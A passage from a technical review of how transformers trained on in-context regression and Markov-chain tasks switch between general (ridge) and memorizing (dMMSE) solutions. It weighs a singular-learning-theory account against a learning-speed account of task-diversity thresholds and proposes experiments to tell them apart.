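A model with an exact free energy need not show transience either. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training of a single layer of linear attention, with and without Langevin noise. Each training prompt has its own task. With ten prompts, the error on new prompts rises during training, and with 100 it falls steadily. The model therefore has a transition with task diversity, but it does not move from ridge to dMMSE because, as Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention cannot express the memorizing solution. Bai and Huang's free energy is also that of a regular model, in which every weight adds the same amount to the average training loss.

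None of this establishes that transformers behave like kernels. The best evidence for separate solutions comes from transformers trained on Markov chains. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy cut the connections inside a network one at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. When the network generalizes, its second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and uses what followed them. When it memorizes, the same layer averages broadly over the sequence to identify the chain. A network that moves from one to the other therefore replaces part of its mechanism rather than just adding detail to it.

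Even there, the two mechanisms are not fully separate. Both rely on a first layer that attends to the previous symbol, and for some architectures a minimal model of the memorizing circuit can also generalize. A general predictor can therefore be a separate circuit in one network and a partly formed memorizing circuit in another.

For regression, the evidence for a rival solution consists of two findings. Raventós and colleagues found a loss barrier between trained models, and Carroll and colleagues found LLC spikes at some of the smaller intermediate values of M. A fixed-feature model cannot produce a real rise in complexity within one run, so the kernel account does not explain the spikes if they are real. However, the slope of the loss could also have produced them.

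Comparisons of kernel learners and feature learners in solvable models give another reason for caution. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varies the number of tasks from 24 to 192 and finds that more tasks narrow the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones, with or without feature learning. With more tasks, the kernel learner improves on new tasks but becomes less accurate on the training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improves on new tasks.

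### What a defender of the SLT account could say

The best reply to Turnbull and Simon is that changing the statistics of the task set changes the loss landscape, and therefore both the loss gap and the complexity gap between ridge and dMMSE. The SLT condition depends on the ratio of those gaps, not on M itself, so it allows memorizing to come later at the same M. This reply is an inference, because Turnbull and Simon did not estimate LLCs for their transformers.

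The loss gap between ridge and dMMSE probably explains little about when memorizing begins. For a given context, the ridge estimate is linear in the task, so its squared error is quadratic in the task. Its average over a task set therefore depends only on the set's mean and covariance, which are the same in all three sets. Any difference in the gap must come from dMMSE, and 256 tasks in eight dimensions are about equally easy to tell apart in each set. Turnbull and Simon also note that dMMSE's error on new tasks differs only slightly between the sets, too little to explain when memorizing begins.

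Complexity is the remaining possible explanation, but it seems to predict the opposite result. The transformers memorized symmetric task sets later, even though these sets should be easier to store because half the tasks are the other half with their signs reversed. The LLC depends on the network as well as the task list, so it could still be higher for symmetric sets, but no measurements so far suggest that it is.

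A stronger version of the reply drops the assumption that the transformer switches from ridge to dMMSE in one step. If the transformer instead leaves ridge through a series of intermediate solutions, each using one more level of statistics, the condition for leaving ridge would involve the loss gap to the next solution, and dMMSE would matter only later. Removing the kurtosis would eliminate most of the loss reduction from the next step, so the first switch would come very late even if the total gap to dMMSE hardly changed. This version would keep the tradeoff between loss and LLC while accepting most of Turnbull and Simon's account. It also resembles Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that intermediate solutions govern the path.

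Researchers could test this with the first two task sets in the table. They could estimate the loss and the LLC as each transformer leaves the ridge solution, then calculate how much the LLC rises for each unit the loss falls. For the SLT account to hold, this ratio must be higher for the set with reduced kurtosis. If the ratio were the same for both sets, the delay would have to come from how quickly gradient descent learns each piece.

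## When the switch comes, and why some models never switch

### The predicted time and the observed time

The switching condition predicts both the order of the solutions and the number of training sequences at which the switch happens. Carroll and colleagues use it only for the order and do not compare the predicted timing with their runs. Their published settings are enough to make that comparison, and the figures below are newly calculated from them.

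The transformer with M = 64 reached its critical time at step 9,200, after about 9.4 million sequences. For the Bayesian switch to happen there, the loss gap and the LLC difference would have to satisfy

$$\frac{\Delta\ell}{\Delta\lambda} = \frac{\log n}{n} \approx \frac{16.1}{9.4 \times 10^6} \approx 0.0000017.$$

With an LLC difference of 100, the loss gap could be only 0.00017 nats per sequence.

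The actual gap is far larger. At the first position, ridge is worse than dMMSE by d/M = 0.125 in squared error, or 0.5 nats at a noise variance of 0.125. That alone is about 3,000 times too much. After j examples, the context contains no information about 8 − j directions of the task, so ridge has a squared error of at least 4, 3, 2 and 1 at positions five to eight. By then dMMSE can nearly always identify the right task among the 64, and its errors at these four positions total less than 0.5 on average. The gap is therefore at least 9.5 in squared error, or 38 nats per sequence, which is more than 200,000 times the value that the condition requires.

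No possible LLC difference is large enough to offset this. A smooth loss rises no faster than a quadratic near its minimum, so an LLC is at most half the number of weights, or about 1.3 million for this network. The table shows the latest time the condition would allow a switch if dMMSE had this maximum LLC and ridge had an LLC of zero.

| M | Loss gap, at least (nats per sequence) | Latest switch allowed (sequences) | Observed critical time (sequences) |
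|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 | 450,000 | 9.4 million |
| 128 | 36 | 480,000 | 15 million |
| 362 | 30 | 590,000 | Still at ridge after 154 million |

The trained models with M = 64 and M = 128 ended with losses similar to that of the dMMSE formula, so the network can achieve most of this advantage. The lower-order terms do not help either, because at M = 64 they would have to favour ridge by more than 330 million nats. Using the training loss, which averages squared error over positions, reduces the gap to 0.6, but the condition would still require an LLC difference of about 350,000.

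If each training sequence counts as one sample, the condition gives a switching time that is wrong by a factor of at least 20, and by far more for any realistic LLC difference. The step-by-step version of the account, in which the transformer leaves ridge through intermediate solutions, allows smaller loss gaps. But a posterior over the whole parameter space does not need to pass through intermediate solutions, so this version requires a different theory, about a learner that can only reach nearby regions.

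### If training steps are not samples

A defender can reply that the number of training steps was never a good proxy for sample size. Cagnetta and Christensen's topic model supports this reply because it separates the two. Its sample size n is the number of documents in a fixed collection, which the transformers can pass over many times. These transformers specialize when there is roughly one training word per unknown probability, which is the scale derived for an ideal learner. By the same count, 64 regression tasks contain 512 unknown numbers and each sequence supplies 16 equations, so an ideal learner would begin to specialize after a few dozen sequences. The 9.4 million sequences in the regression run probably reflect how much optimization the switch needs, not how much evidence it needs.

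If each step, with its 1,024 sequences, counts as one sample and the loss is the averaged squared error, the condition requires an LLC difference of about 600 at M = 64, which is much more plausible. But the theory doesn't justify counting 1,024 independent sequences as one sample, and if we can choose the conversion freely, we can fit the time of any single switch.

Comparing different values of M is a better test because a constant conversion factor mostly cancels. Between M = 46 and M = 64, the critical time rises from 3,300 to 9,200 steps. The loss gap hardly changes, since dMMSE needs only slightly more context to choose among 64 tasks than among 46. To explain this, the LLC difference would have to more than double when the number of tasks rises by 39%, but the LLC estimates are level in this range. The learning rate was also rising during this period, and its running total was almost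 eight times as high at step 9,200 as at step 3,300. Each value of M has only one run, so part of the increase in critical time may be due to chance. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that evidence grows sublinearly, which would reduce the mismatch, but they fit the exponent to the transformers' behaviour.

The reply also affects how to interpret the task-diversity threshold. If 154 million training sequences may amount to only a small number of samples, a transformer still at the ridge solution when training ends neither contradicts nor supports the theory.

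### Four explanations for the threshold

With unlimited data and a network that can represent dMMSE, the posterior switches from ridge to dMMSE at every finite M, but the transformers with M of 362 or more did not switch. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons and do not settle on one.

#### Limited capacity

The network may be unable to represent dMMSE well enough to beat ridge. Linear attention, which Bai and Huang analyse, is an extreme case because it cannot express dMMSE at any M. For this explanation to apply to the main regression transformer, the model would have to become unable to represent dMMSE well enough once M reaches about 256.

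Model size has some effect on the threshold. Carroll and colleagues found slightly lower thresholds in their smaller transformers, and Raventós and colleagues raised the threshold by adding layers or widening the embedding. But Carroll and colleagues' narrowest networks have a quarter of the width, and so about a sixteenth of the weights. If the threshold were a storage limit set by the number of weights, it should have fallen by much more.

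Storage does not obviously limit the network either, since the 362 tasks consist of 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million weights. Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer model with only about 1.6 million weights in its layers, yet more data still moved it away from ridge at M = 16,384. Depth could explain the difference, because comparing a context with hundreds of stored tasks takes computation as well as memory, and the main regression transformer has only two layers.

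A network also does not need to store every task to beat ridge. If it has room for 128 of the 362 tasks, it could store those and treat the rest as Gaussian. That predictor is the best one for a learner that knows only those 128 tasks, so its average loss is lower than ridge's. An explanation based on limited capacity must therefore account for why the network does not learn even part of the task set. The network might lack room for both rules at once, but nobody has tested this in regression.

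#### Too little training

The models might leave ridge if training continued, because the critical time rises with M and the losses at M = 182 and M = 256 were still falling when training stopped. But the critical time near the threshold is not close to the end of training, and the model with M = 362 stayed close to ridge for about 125 million sequences after its critical time. Raventós and colleagues also trained their small model four times as long, and above the threshold it still approached ridge.

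Raventós and colleagues conclude that, above the threshold, more data brings a model closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this in an appendix they title a refutation. In their regression runs with M = 256 and M = 512, the transformer approached both predictors but approached dMMSE faster. Its relative distance, which runs from 0 at ridge to 1 at dMMSE, kept rising. They think a model at any M they examined would probably turn away from ridge eventually, though it might take a very long time.

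The two sets of measurements are compatible. Let D be the distance between the predictions of ridge and dMMSE, p the transformer's position along the line from ridge to dMMSE, and e the size of its error in all other directions. Then

$$\text{distance to ridge}^2 = p^2D^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{distance to dMMSE}^2 = (1-p)^2D^2 + e^2.$$

If D = 1 and p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while e² falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the squared distance to ridge falls from 0.11 to 0.09, even though the transformer has moved towards dMMSE. A shrinking distance to ridge therefore does not show that a model will stay near ridge.

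Still, the results of Wurgaft and colleagues do not amount to a refutation of Raventós and colleagues, who placed the thresholds of their two models above M = 2,000. The drift that Wurgaft and colleagues highlight is at M = 256 and M = 512, where the models of Raventós and colleagues also move towards dMMSE with more training. The set-ups also differ, since at d = 8 Wurgaft and colleagues use a noise variance of about 0.03, an eighth of the usual value in the earlier work. Settling the dispute would require measuring p in the original set-up at M = 32,768.

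Cagnetta and Christensen conclude more generally that transience is inevitable as the training collection grows, unless a constraint on parameters or training budget stops the learner from specializing. Their transformers specialized once the collection was large enough, even at values of M where the general solution came first. This is evidence against a limit on M that applies regardless of data and training. But the result concerns what a separately tuned network can learn from n documents. A single regression run has a limited training budget, which is one of their exceptions.

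#### Lost plasticity

Later steps may matter less than earlier ones because the network has become harder to change. Carroll and colleagues note that the threshold lies roughly where the rising critical time meets the general fall in LLC. In a similar transformer Hoogland and colleagues studied, many internal weights collapsed towards zero as the LLC fell, which could make it harder for a new solution to develop.

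The coincidence is rough, and a collapsed weight may recover. When a layer-normalization weight reaches zero, its gradient depends on the entries of the next matrix, so training can restore the weight unless those entries are also zero. A direct test would copy the model trained on unlimited tasks before and after its collapse, then train both copies on the same 64 tasks, with the same constant learning rate and fresh optimizer states. If the later copy took much longer to reach dMMSE, or never reached it, that would be good evidence that the model had lost plasticity.

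The learning rate can also hold a model back, as seems to have happened in some of Wurgaft and colleagues' constant-rate runs. Carroll and colleagues kept the rate constant for their last 100,000 steps, which could explain why M = 182 and M = 256 finished in between. It is unlikely to explain the whole threshold, because Raventós and colleagues found a threshold even though their learning rate fell during the second half of training.

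#### Training that is not Bayesian

Gradient training may not follow the posterior. The timing calculation supports this, and it shows that the mismatch also occurs below the threshold. At M = 64, the transformer reaches dMMSE, but it leaves ridge long after a Bayesian learner would have. The threshold may be the value of M at which this delay becomes longer than the training run.

Calling the process "not Bayesian" doesn't explain what sets the delay. The most developed candidate explanation is the speed at which gradient descent builds each solution.

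### A race between two circuits

The learning-speed account comes from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024). They trained a small transformer on a classification task with M fixed item-label pairs. Each sequence showed N = 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could recall the label from its weights or copy it from the context.

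Nguyen and Reddy simplified the network to two parts whose outputs add up. A feedforward network memorizes labels, and an attention head copies them. Two numbers describe the head: β sets how strongly it attends to the matching item, and w sets how strongly the copied label affects the output. Near the start of training, both numbers change at a rate proportional to a common speed r:

$$\dot{w} = r\,(e^{\beta} - c_2 w), \qquad \dot{\beta} = r\,e^{\beta} w, \qquad r = c_1/N.$$

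A dot marks the rate of change over training.

The quantity c₁ is the average probability that the memorizing part assigns to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls as that part learns, and c₂ also depends only on how well that part has memorized. Memorization therefore removes the error that would otherwise train the copying head, so copying never develops if memorization finishes first.

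The model learns to copy if that takes less time than memorizing M pairs. The time to learn copying is proportional to N, the number of items in the context, and doesn't depend on M. Nguyen and Reddy measured the memorization time separately and found that it grows as M to the power 0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold for M proportional to N to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In their transformers, the measured exponent was 1.41, which means that doubling N multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

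That agreement is strong evidence because the exponent came from a different experiment. Limited capacity did not cause the threshold, which was near 10,000 pairs, because the memorizing part could learn every dataset tested, from 500 to 50,000 pairs. The theory also predicts that the time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting value of β. Across about 250 random seeds near the threshold, runs either learned to copy fairly early or never did, with few in between.

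The theory applies only partly to regression. In this classification task, memorization and copying can each solve the training problem. Once copying develops, memorization slows by a factor of about e^(−w). Copying then fades only if a penalty on large weights acts more strongly on the attention head than on the memorizing part. Carroll and colleagues used no such penalty, but their models still moved away from the ridge solution because dMMSE has lower loss.

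Speed could set the timing in regression, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a prediction puts weight p on dMMSE and 1 − p on ridge. Its excess loss is (1 − p)²Δ, where Δ is the loss gap, so the gradient pushing p upwards is 2(1 − p)Δ. For a given learning rate, the time to leave ridge is proportional to 1/Δ. The SLT condition depends on Δ in almost the same way, so a critical time that rises with M is not evidence for one account over the other.

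### Two thresholds in Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, April 2026) combines learning speed and capacity. Its two-layer transformers learn from M fixed Markov chains with ten symbols. They first predict from how often each symbol occurs. What comes next depends on M:

- **Below about 94 chains**, the transformer goes on to memorize the chains.
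- **Between about 94 and 7,000**, it first learns a general rule based on pairs of neighbouring symbols, then gives it up and memorizes.
- **Above about 7,000**, it should keep the general rule however long training lasts.

Learning speed sets the boundary at 94. The time the general rule takes to form does not depend on M, while memorizing takes longer as M grows. Gibson, Cui and Reddy describe the output as a weighted average of two circuits. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better, and the other circuit then receives a smaller gradient. A small early advantage can therefore decide which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

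They tested this with two interventions. Slowing the general circuit roughly doubled the boundary. Speeding up memorization, by telling the network which chain produced each sequence, raised the boundary about tenfold. At M = 94, some of the 64 runs, each with a different random seed, formed the general circuit early, while the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

The boundary at 7,000 is less certain because the loss of the largest-M models was still falling. Gibson, Cui and Reddy measured how long the general rule lasted before the training loss dropped below that of the best general predictor. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − M)². If that relationship holds, the general rule would last about 12 times as long at M = 6,000 as at M = 3,500, and a model at M = 7,000 would never switch, however long it trained. The 7,000 figure comes from a fitted curve, although extrapolating the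 share of memorized chains gives a similar figure of about 5,000.

They trace this limit to the part of the network that turns a summary of the sequence into the stored chain's probabilities. In a minimal model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from that part lowered the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that reads symbol pairs barely changed it. The explanation is plausible, but they call it only likely, and the minimal model leaves out the competing general circuit.

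The boundary at 94 separates models that reach the general solution from those that never do, and it corresponds in regression to the start of detours through ridge, at M of about 6 to 16. The boundary at 7,000 separates models that later leave the general solution from those that stay, and it corresponds to the task-diversity threshold. The crossing of the LLC estimates is evidence only about where detours start, and a race between circuits competes directly with the SLT account as an explanation for that.

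### Telling speed from complexity

Both accounts predict that ridge comes first at intermediate M and that the switch comes later for larger M. The following experiments would distinguish between them.

| Experiment | If learning speed decides | If loss and LLC decide |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the weights that build one solution | The M where detours begin moves | It stays the same |
| Train many seeds near that M | Runs split into two groups | Runs agree, with gradual change across M |
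| Vary the number of distinct sequences and the number of steps separately | The switch follows the steps | The switch follows the distinct sequences |

The first experiment is the most direct because it leaves the loss and the LLC of both solutions unchanged. In Markov chains, the result favours learning speed. Nobody has reported the same test for regression, where researchers would first need to identify which weights build ridge and which build dMMSE. They should also change the learning rate of those weights rather than scale their gradients, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size and would cancel most of the scaling.

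The experiment also assumes that different weights build the two solutions. If ridge is instead an early approximation of dMMSE, as Turnbull and Simon argue, slowing the weights that build ridge would probably slow dMMSE too, making the result harder to interpret.

Carroll and colleagues started all their models from the same weights, so their runs cannot show whether outcomes split across seeds. The most informative place to look for a split is the task diversity at which detours begin. A split at the task-diversity threshold would be less informative, because it could also come from some runs getting stuck behind a loss barrier, which both accounts allow.

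In the third experiment, the transformers would train repeatedly on fixed sets of sequences of different sizes. Researchers would need to measure the loss on new sequences from the training tasks, because a network that sees the same sequences often enough can also memorize their noise.

A different experiment would test whether capacity is the limit at the threshold. Carroll and colleagues' task sets are nested, so a model that has reached dMMSE at M = 128 could continue training as the set grows to 182, 256 and then 362 tasks. If its loss at M = 362 were still lower than ridge's and stayed lower with further training, the network could represent a better solution that ordinary training does not find. That would rule out limited capacity at that M, and the obstacle would be getting from ridge to dMMSE during training. If the model went back to ridge, limited capacity would become a much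 more likely explanation.
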